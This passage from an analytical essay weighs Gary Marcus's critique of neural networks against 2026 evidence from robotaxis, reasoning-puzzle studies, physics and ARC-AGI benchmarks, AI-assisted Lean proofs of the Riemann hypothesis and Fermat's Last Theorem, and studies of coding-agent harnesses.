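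In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Baidu said that Apollo Go had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo's California service alone reached about 357,000 a week in September 2026, but the dates are nearly a year apart, so the figures don't show which company is ahead now. Ride counts also leave out how often the cars crash or staff help them. Apollo Go clearly passes the first test, and its scale makes it unlikely that driverless taxis depend on something only Waymo can do.

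### Why Cruise closed

Cruise was once ahead of Waymo in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. It was designed to pull over after most collisions, which is usually the safe response.

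Cruise made things much worse by not being open with regulators about the dragging. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped its driverless operations across the country. Brooks notes that Cruise also admitted people had been intervening a few percent of the time. If each stop lasts one minute and the cars average 15 mph, Waymo's current rate in California would be about 0.1%, though the two companies may not count the same things as interventions.

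General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, saying that expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The crash revealed a weakness in the software, but Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in the same city by then with a much better record. Cruise's closure is therefore better evidence that a company can lose trust and funding before its software is ready than that the software could never have worked. General Motors moved the work into driver assistance for the cars it sells, where a person is still responsible for whatever the software can't handle.

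## How language models now handle unfamiliar problems

The first premise of Marcus's argument is that neural networks do badly far from their training examples. Robotaxi records are little help in testing this, because outsiders can't tell which street scenes were new to the software. Language models are easier to test, since researchers can write problems that have never appeared anywhere. The results in 2025 gave the critics good reason to be confident. By December 2026 the best models had solved problems that very few people expected them to solve so soon, but AI agents still failed at a lot of ordinary work.

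### Apple's puzzles

The critics' best-known evidence came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually bigger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

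The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did about as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

This looks like what Marcus would predict. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi can solve it with any number of disks, given enough patience, so a model that can solve it with five disks but not ten seems not to have learned the rule.

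But a steady rate of small slips would produce the same collapse. A tower of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and one illegal move ruins the answer. If slips are independent, the formula behind the march of nines gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves needed | If each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
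| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would complete the shortest eight-disk solution, which takes 255 moves, without a mistake about 77% of the time. With twelve disks, the shortest solution takes 4,095 moves, and its success rate would fall below 2%, though it would follow the rule equally well at both sizes.

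A reply appeared within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the study didn't "distinguish reasoning from typing". A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the answer would take about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write at once. A fairer test might accept a short program that prints the moves. The reply also points out that river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but the study counted the models as failing them.

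Both complaints are right, but they don't explain all the failures. The models were already failing at about ten disks, where the answer needs only some 10,000 tokens. One model also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could complete the 31 moves for five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger river crossings were rare in the training data. Another explanation, given in the reply, is that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating pattern, while a river crossing takes some trial and error. The Apple study can't separate the two explanations because the less familiar puzzle also needed more searching.

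### Altered physics problems

A better test would take a problem that models have probably seen and change it without making it much harder. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one problem changes a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. A solver has to find or reconstruct the original work, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points. Solving it took one of the paper's authors about a day.

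The researchers ran five AI agents on the problems, with and without web search:

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The weaker models sometimes made the mistake that critics predict. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. On another problem, Opus similarly took its starting values from a published paper, although the question gave different ones. It didn't do this when it had no web search, so finding the paper seems to have caused the error.

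Astra did much better. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. With web search, it failed only one problem, which no model solved. That problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depends on reading the question rather loosely.

The researchers ran the full test only once, so Astra's score isn't precise. A model that was right 90% of the time would get at least 49 out of 50 about 3% of the time. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI to help with their solutions, and they graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test that includes derivations under modified conditions, points out that a final number can match the reference answer even if the argument behind it is invalid. The remaining failures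 on that test included missing arguments as well as bad algebra.

Critics can also reply that most agents did about as well without web search, even though many of the problems need formulas that the question doesn't supply. The agents had evidently memorised much of the research literature. The problems were new but close to published work, and Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research. So the test shows that the best models can usually handle variations on familiar problems, but it doesn't measure how they do when nothing similar exists.

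### Puzzles that each need a new rule

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure what he means by intelligence, the ability to learn something new efficiently, so each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. It has to work out what the change was and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with three shapes in each grid:

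| | Left | Middle | Right | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, 2 squares | blue, 3 squares | green, 5 squares | the 5-square shape, now red |
| Example 2 | green, 6 squares | red, 4 squares | blue, 1 square | the 6-square shape, now blue |
| Example 3 | green, 4 squares | blue, 2 squares | red, 7 squares | the 7-square shape, now blue |
| Test | red, 3 squares | blue, 8 squares | green, 6 squares | ? |

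1. After two examples, a solver might think the rule is to keep the green shape and give it the colour of the shape farthest away. That fits both.
2. The third example rules this out, because the green shape disappears.
3. A rule that fits all three is to keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest.
4. The answer to the test is therefore the 8-square shape, now red.

As with Marcus's even numbers, more than one rule fits the early examples, and the solver has to find the one a person would. Remembering the answers to old puzzles doesn't help much.

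The first two versions of ARC-AGI use grids like these. The third is Chollet's set of small games, in which the player also has to discover the goal. ARC Prize runs the third version in two ways. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the model developer's own memory features, which keep the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories.

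| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | – | under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

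Most of these figures come from ARC Prize, including its pages on the 2025 results and Claude Opus 5. The standard scores for November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The oldest version, ARC-AGI-1, no longer distinguishes the leading models, because GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Google's newest models all score 98.5% on it.

For the human comparison, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, play the games. For each level, it took the median number of moves among the players who finished, so people who gave up don't lower the human result. Astra, with its memory features, used about half as many moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won.

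Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact notation for where objects were, what each control did, and the order of moves to make. When ARC Prize let it run code during a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find a route. It then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. This is fairly close to the model of the situation that critics said was missing, one that the system tests and corrects.

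But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay human players for about 1,000 completed games at ARC Prize's rates.

The developer's setup is arguably a fairer comparison with the people who played, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, where the best score is 81.2%.

Cheaper systems have improved too. ARC Prize also holds a contest in which entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

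*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files that it can read later. Unlike Marcus's 1998 networks, which could learn only by adjusting their weights, the agent can learn a new rule by writing it down, and the model's parameters do not change in response to the test games.

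One weakness of ARC-AGI as a test of the critics' premise is that a good score on one version doesn't reliably carry over to the next. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 78.1% to 5.8%. These two models may not have had special memory features, but Astra's worst result on the standard setup was still 17.5%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the drop should have been smaller.

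Developers can also practise for the private games by training a model on the public games or on imitations of them, because the private games have new rules but the same format. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is close to the score of Opus 4.5, a far larger general-purpose model, a year earlier. In Chollet's terms, a developer can partly "buy" skill at ARC-AGI-2 through training, as with chess.

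### Problems with no known answer

When mathematicians have failed to solve a problem, its answer can't be in the training data. The most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are closely connected to how prime numbers are spread out. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any point is always close to a standard estimate.

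AI got there in stages during 2026:

- **August.** Anthropic reported that a member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to take a "real stab" at the hypothesis. It failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous best was 41.6%.
- **October.** AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked this proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".
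- **November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the 20th that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, noted that experts would still need to check the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day as a proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis.

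Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so a critic could not easily claim that the person supplied the part that takes intelligence in every recent result.

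In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof but said that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

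The theorems were new, but the proofs presumably use many techniques from the enormous amount of mathematics the models were trained on, so how far these problems were from the training examples depends on what "far" means. The Riemann proof is hard to judge because nobody has produced a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

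Either answer weakens the critics' argument that networks do badly far from their training examples. If the Riemann hypothesis was far from anything in the training data, that premise is false, at least in mathematics. If it was close, because the proof combines known techniques, then "close" includes a huge range of problems, even one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. In that case, the premise could be true without greatly limiting what the models can do in mathematics.

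That doesn't automatically transfer to driving, where a car often can't try again. ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move, and a bad move only wastes a turn.

### Work without a clear question

Most work doesn't come with an exact statement of the goal, as a theorem does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

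The physics problems would take a world expert up to a day, and Astra solved nearly all of them. So length can't be the main reason OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on these shorter research tasks. They probably fail because a research task may depend on unwritten knowledge about a company's systems and about what the person who set it wanted, while a physics problem contains everything needed to judge the answer.

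This is only partly a problem of rare cases. Serving code may be unusual compared with the public code that models learn from, or it may just be difficult, and OpenAI's averages don't distinguish between these explanations. The averages also depend on which tasks people gave the agents. Staff may now give them harder tasks than they did in March, which would mean the agents have improved more than the figures show.

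Deciding what to work on may be harder still. Chandra and colleagues say that a good researcher who gets stuck looks for a simpler but equally interesting problem, and that current agents aren't good at this. When they asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find dull. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions. Still, they have just shown that AI can match experts at calculation, so they have no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

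*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines "jaggedness" as expert performance on many hard tasks alongside failure on others that most people find simple. GPT-5.6 Sol may be the strangest example. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had proved a longstanding conjecture about networks of points and lines, but did badly at ARC-AGI-3. In one of its games, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI then let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history, and it solved all six levels.

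Some jaggedness therefore comes from how people run a model, and developers can fix that part. But if two settings can make that much difference, a customer has little chance of predicting from a model's best results how it will do on a new job.

### What is left of the rare-case argument

Critics have made several claims about rare cases, and the 2026 results affect them differently.

- **Models can only repeat what they have seen, with small changes.** This is no longer tenable. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat.
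- **Models can't learn a new task from a little experience.** This is false for small games with fixed rules. Whether it holds for a new job, which might take a person months to learn, is still open.
- **A small change to a familiar problem is enough to break a model.** This is still often true of weaker models and occasionally true of strong ones. It matters in practice because many products use cheaper models to save money.
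- **Nobody can tell in advance where a model will fail.** This survives almost untouched. It may even matter more as models improve, because people check the work of a system less carefully when it is nearly always right.
- **Models do worst when nobody has defined the task.** The evidence supports this so far, but it is thin, and the success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months.

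The last two claims are a much bigger problem for people who want to hand over a job completely than for people who can define the task and check the result.

Marcus said Astra was a genuine advance but would struggle with open-ended tasks, and OpenAI's figures fit that fairly well. His claim is narrower than his original one about distance from the training examples. How well a model handles a task now seems to depend on whether the answer can be checked. Even a familiar task, such as a routine business decision, can be impossible to check for years.

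ARC Prize has responded by planning a harder test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas and not just known ones. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, so defenders of deep learning would be a little unfair to it if they complained that critics keep changing the standard. But a claim does become less convincing each time it can be defended only with a new test. The Riemann proof probably already contains some invention, though it is hard to be sure while nobody can read it.

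Other critics now focus on what networks cost rather than what they can do. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that would turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and gives priority to the simplest that fit. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than the leading 2025 contest entries. Case and Danger also combined it with the best neural entry from 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

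Those scores suggest that explicit rules can save a lot of computing power. But they are far below the 91.25% that won in 2026, so they don't show that neural networks lack some necessary ability. Marcus would say that his conclusion was always about deep learning alone, and that an agent that writes and runs programs is already more than a neural network.

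## Whether the successes belong to deep learning or to the systems around it

A coding agent joins a neural network to ordinary software, so both sides can claim its successes. Defenders of deep learning think the network did the work and the rest is plumbing. Marcus thinks the rest is the help he always said networks would need. Driverless cars invite the same argument, and in both cases people tend to run together three different claims:

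- **The system has parts that nobody trained.** This is true of nearly every product, and neither side disputes it.
- **The system would do much worse today without those parts.** Researchers can test this by taking a part away.
- **No amount of further training could replace those parts.** Marcus needs something like this if hybrid systems are to be necessary and not just convenient. It's much harder to test, because next year's network may manage what this year's can't.

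Removing part of a system shows whether the system needs it, but not how much credit it deserves. Suppose a model solves 10% of some problems by itself, a tool solves none by itself, and together they solve 90%. Removing the tool lowers the score by 80 percentage points, and removing the model lowers it by 90. Those drops add up to 170 points, more than the 90 the whole system scored, so they can't be each part's share of the credit.

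### What nobody trained in a driverless car

In 2022 Chollet wrote that driverless cars had come from years of engineering on systems with "millions of lines of human-written code", rather than from adding data and scaling up a model. Waymo has since described a system that relies much more on training. By August 2026, it was advocating replacing its early specialised modules with fewer, larger models that learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". This is close to Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

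Waymo gives no line count to compare with Chollet's, and a count wouldn't prove much, since a line that saves a log file counts the same as one that stops the car. Looking at what the untrained parts do is more useful.

- **Maps.** The driving model doesn't have to learn the layout of its service area, because the car carries a detailed map. But trained networks help to make the map. An AI-driven system keeps it up to date, and Waymo lists map-making among the tasks of its main model.
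- **Safety checks.** A separate layer compares each proposed path with fixed limits from physics and traffic law. For example, the Highway Code's formula gives a braking distance of about 14 metres from 30 mph, so a check could reject any path that leaves only 10 metres to stop. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" too, so it isn't purely hand-written.
- **Rules for stopping.** People also chose Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights and Cruise's rule of pulling over after most collisions. Cruise's rule did terrible harm in the October 2023 crash, so hand-written rules have rare cases of their own.

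Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further than Waymo towards training a single end-to-end network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its "safety bar at the scale that we operate".

Thirumalai's view deserves some weight because Waymo has the best published record. But as Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo because of its head start. Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't settle the matter, because their sensors, onboard computers and driverless mileage all differ.

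Both sides could be right about a safety check. Suppose a trained planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles, and the check catches 99% of them. A dangerous path then gets through once every million miles. In Karpathy's terms, the network accounts for four nines and the check for two. The network plans nearly every mile correctly, but without the check the car would follow dangerous paths 100 times as often.

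The check can do this only if it doesn't miss the same things as the planner. If both rely on the same software to detect a lorry, and that software misses it, both will treat the path as safe.

### How a language model uses tools

A language model produces only tokens, so other software has to do everything else. Programmers call this software a harness or scaffold. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

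- **Code execution.** To add up 10,000 numbers, the model can write a three-line program. The computer then does the sums without the small slips that ruin long answers.
- **Search.** The model writes a query and the harness returns web pages or files. "Search" can also mean trying many possible solutions and keeping the ones that pass a test.
- **Proof checking.** The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts or rejects it.

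Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the types match. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where many AI agents can work on one large proof. A submission has to prove exactly the target statement, without added assumptions or "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Agents can also submit a proof that the target is false.

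None of this guarantees that the formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the intended mathematics. On their platform, people therefore review the main statements and definitions and leave the rest to the agents.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a real example of Lean rejecting a file and Claude working out how to fix it:

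1. Claude writes a file that opens two sections of Lean's mathematical library, so that it can use short names from both.
2. Lean rejects the file, with "Ambiguous term" errors on several lines.
3. Claude traces the errors to the name Gamma. In one section it means a function on complex numbers, and in the other it means a family of groups.
4. Claude decides to use the full name or a different notation, which leaves only one possible meaning when Lean checks the file again.

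That was only a naming mistake, but Lean catches mathematical mistakes in the same way. Suppose a model replaces n − 1 + 1 with n, for a non-negative whole number n. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for such numbers, so the step fails when n is 0. The model can fix this by first proving that n is at least 1.

In both examples, Lean detects that something is wrong, and the model has to work out why and what to do instead.

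### Fermat's Last Theorem, with and without a platform

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude agents wrote over 11 days in August.

Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following a route that human mathematicians had already worked out. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project with the same aim, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. But Anthropic's staff wrote only the one-line goal in Lean, and their other contributions were comments on priorities and encouragement.

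The August run seemed to support people who credit the surrounding system. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph of what they had proved and what they still needed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, wrote that Prove2Me "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof.

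Then Anthropic took the platform away. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with general-purpose tools and no researcher steering the work:

| | August run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and a shared code repository |
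| Steering by a researcher | Occasional | None |
| Starting material | The goal and existing Lean libraries | The goal, 59 intermediate statements, a one-sentence sketch, definitions, and 47 lemmas from the August proof |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | Under 2 million lines |

The second run shows that a newer model can finish this proof without Prove2Me. How much the model contributed to the improvement is unclear, because Anthropic also changed the number of agents and gave them a head start with the 59 intermediate statements, which had already divided up much of the problem. A cleaner test would give both models the same starting material and run each one with and without the platform.

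The agents still depended on some ordinary engineering. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, so they rebuilt part of what Prove2Me had provided. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left. Earlier, when Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

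Removing Lean would probably have mattered much more, but neither run did that. The August proof uses 29,511 theorems. If Claude had proved each one correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no checker, the chance of all of them being correct would have been about one in seven trillion. An even chance would have required an error rate of at most about one in 43,000 theorems. Some errors would have been harmless, but nobody could have trusted a proof of that length without checking it.

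Needing a checker is poor evidence that a system can't reason, because mathematicians need outside checks too. Reviewers found a serious gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993, and it took him a year to fix.

Claude also did some of the checking. Agents usually reviewed a statement before others tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working through a case the first had only argued about. Lean would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, but agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to write one.

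In his interview with Hoffmann, Marcus compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow, deliberate reasoning. The division of labour in the Fermat project was somewhat different from the one he proposed. Claude did most of the deliberate reasoning, and Lean mainly checked the result, though it has built-in routines that can fill in simple steps.

### Marcus on coding agents

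Marcus makes his case most strongly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he calls it "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic rules, as he has long recommended. His main evidence is leaked source code, in which one 3,167-line file contains if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code succeeds because of this combination, not because of scaling. He also applies the label to AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and to any model that calls code.

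He thinks the hybrid approach is only a starting point, and he also wants systems with explicit knowledge and models of the world. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes the broader academic case against the idea that scaling is all AI needs. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) gives much of the credit for the proof to Alpöge's guidance.

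The leaked file shows that engineers wrote many rules, but not that the rules made the agent good. Testing that requires running the same model without them. METR (2026) came close to this test by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, one of METR's standard harnesses. METR compared the length of task each setup could complete, and resampled the results many times to see how much depended on chance. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, so neither setup was clearly better. OpenAI's Codex harness beat METR's alternative for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of samples.

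This weakens the claim that Claude Code's particular rules explain its success. It doesn't show whether a model needs a harness at all, because METR's agents had one too. Marcus can still argue that the useful symbolic part is the ability to run code, which both setups provide.

His opponents reply that the model writes the code and decides when to use it. In ARC Prize's maze game, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program, and the software that ran it contained nothing specific to mazes. Marcus's 1998 networks could not learn the general rule for copying a string of digits, which a model states when it writes a program to copy any string.

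That seems to me the best argument on the deep-learning side. But Marcus can reasonably answer that if the network needs another program to apply the rule reliably, it still lacks something that symbolic software has.

Sutton rejects hybrids more firmly. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. But Sutton originally wanted to keep out human knowledge of the particular problem. A general programming language contains no instructions for solving a maze, and Lean contains no plan for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. So Marcus could be right that symbolic tools help, and Sutton could be right that people shouldn't use them to hand-code the solution.

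### Taking parts away

Other comparisons give very different estimates of how much a harness matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness around the same model moved its pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) found much larger differences in public leaderboard results. Harnesses designed for a particular test beat generic ones in 34 of 36 pairs, usually by 20 to 50 points. But some of the generic entries only prompted the model for an answer, and developers have more reason to publish a specialised harness when it works. These results probably show that replacing a poor setup with a suitable one helps a lot, while choosing between two good coding harnesses makes little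 difference to what the model can solve.

Even then, the choice can greatly affect cost. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that was nearly 100 times more energy-efficient, though he acknowledges that they built it for a specific purpose. A company paying for millions of tasks may care more about cost than about which side wins the argument over AGI.

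How far a model's score falls also depends on which tool is removed. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra solved only three fewer of the 50 physics problems, but without its developer's memory features, it scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, the memory features made a difference of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller gap could mean newer models need less help, but it had to shrink as the standard score rose, because no model can score above 100%.

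The history of the hand-written parts may be more informative. Waymo has merged many of its specialised modules, and Anthropic managed without Prove2Me. In both cases, developers removed structure that had helped organise the work, but they kept Waymo's path checks and Lean, both of which can reject a bad result. Better training reduces the need for the organising structure, but an independent check remains useful as long as the model makes mistakes.

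Waymo could test this in its simulator by running the same scenes with the safety layer on and off, then repeating the comparison with each new driving model. It could also publish how often the layer rejects a path on real roads. If rejections became rarer while the safety rules stayed the same, safety would depend more on the trained planner. If engineers had to add new rules for every city, Chollet's 2022 description would still be largely right.
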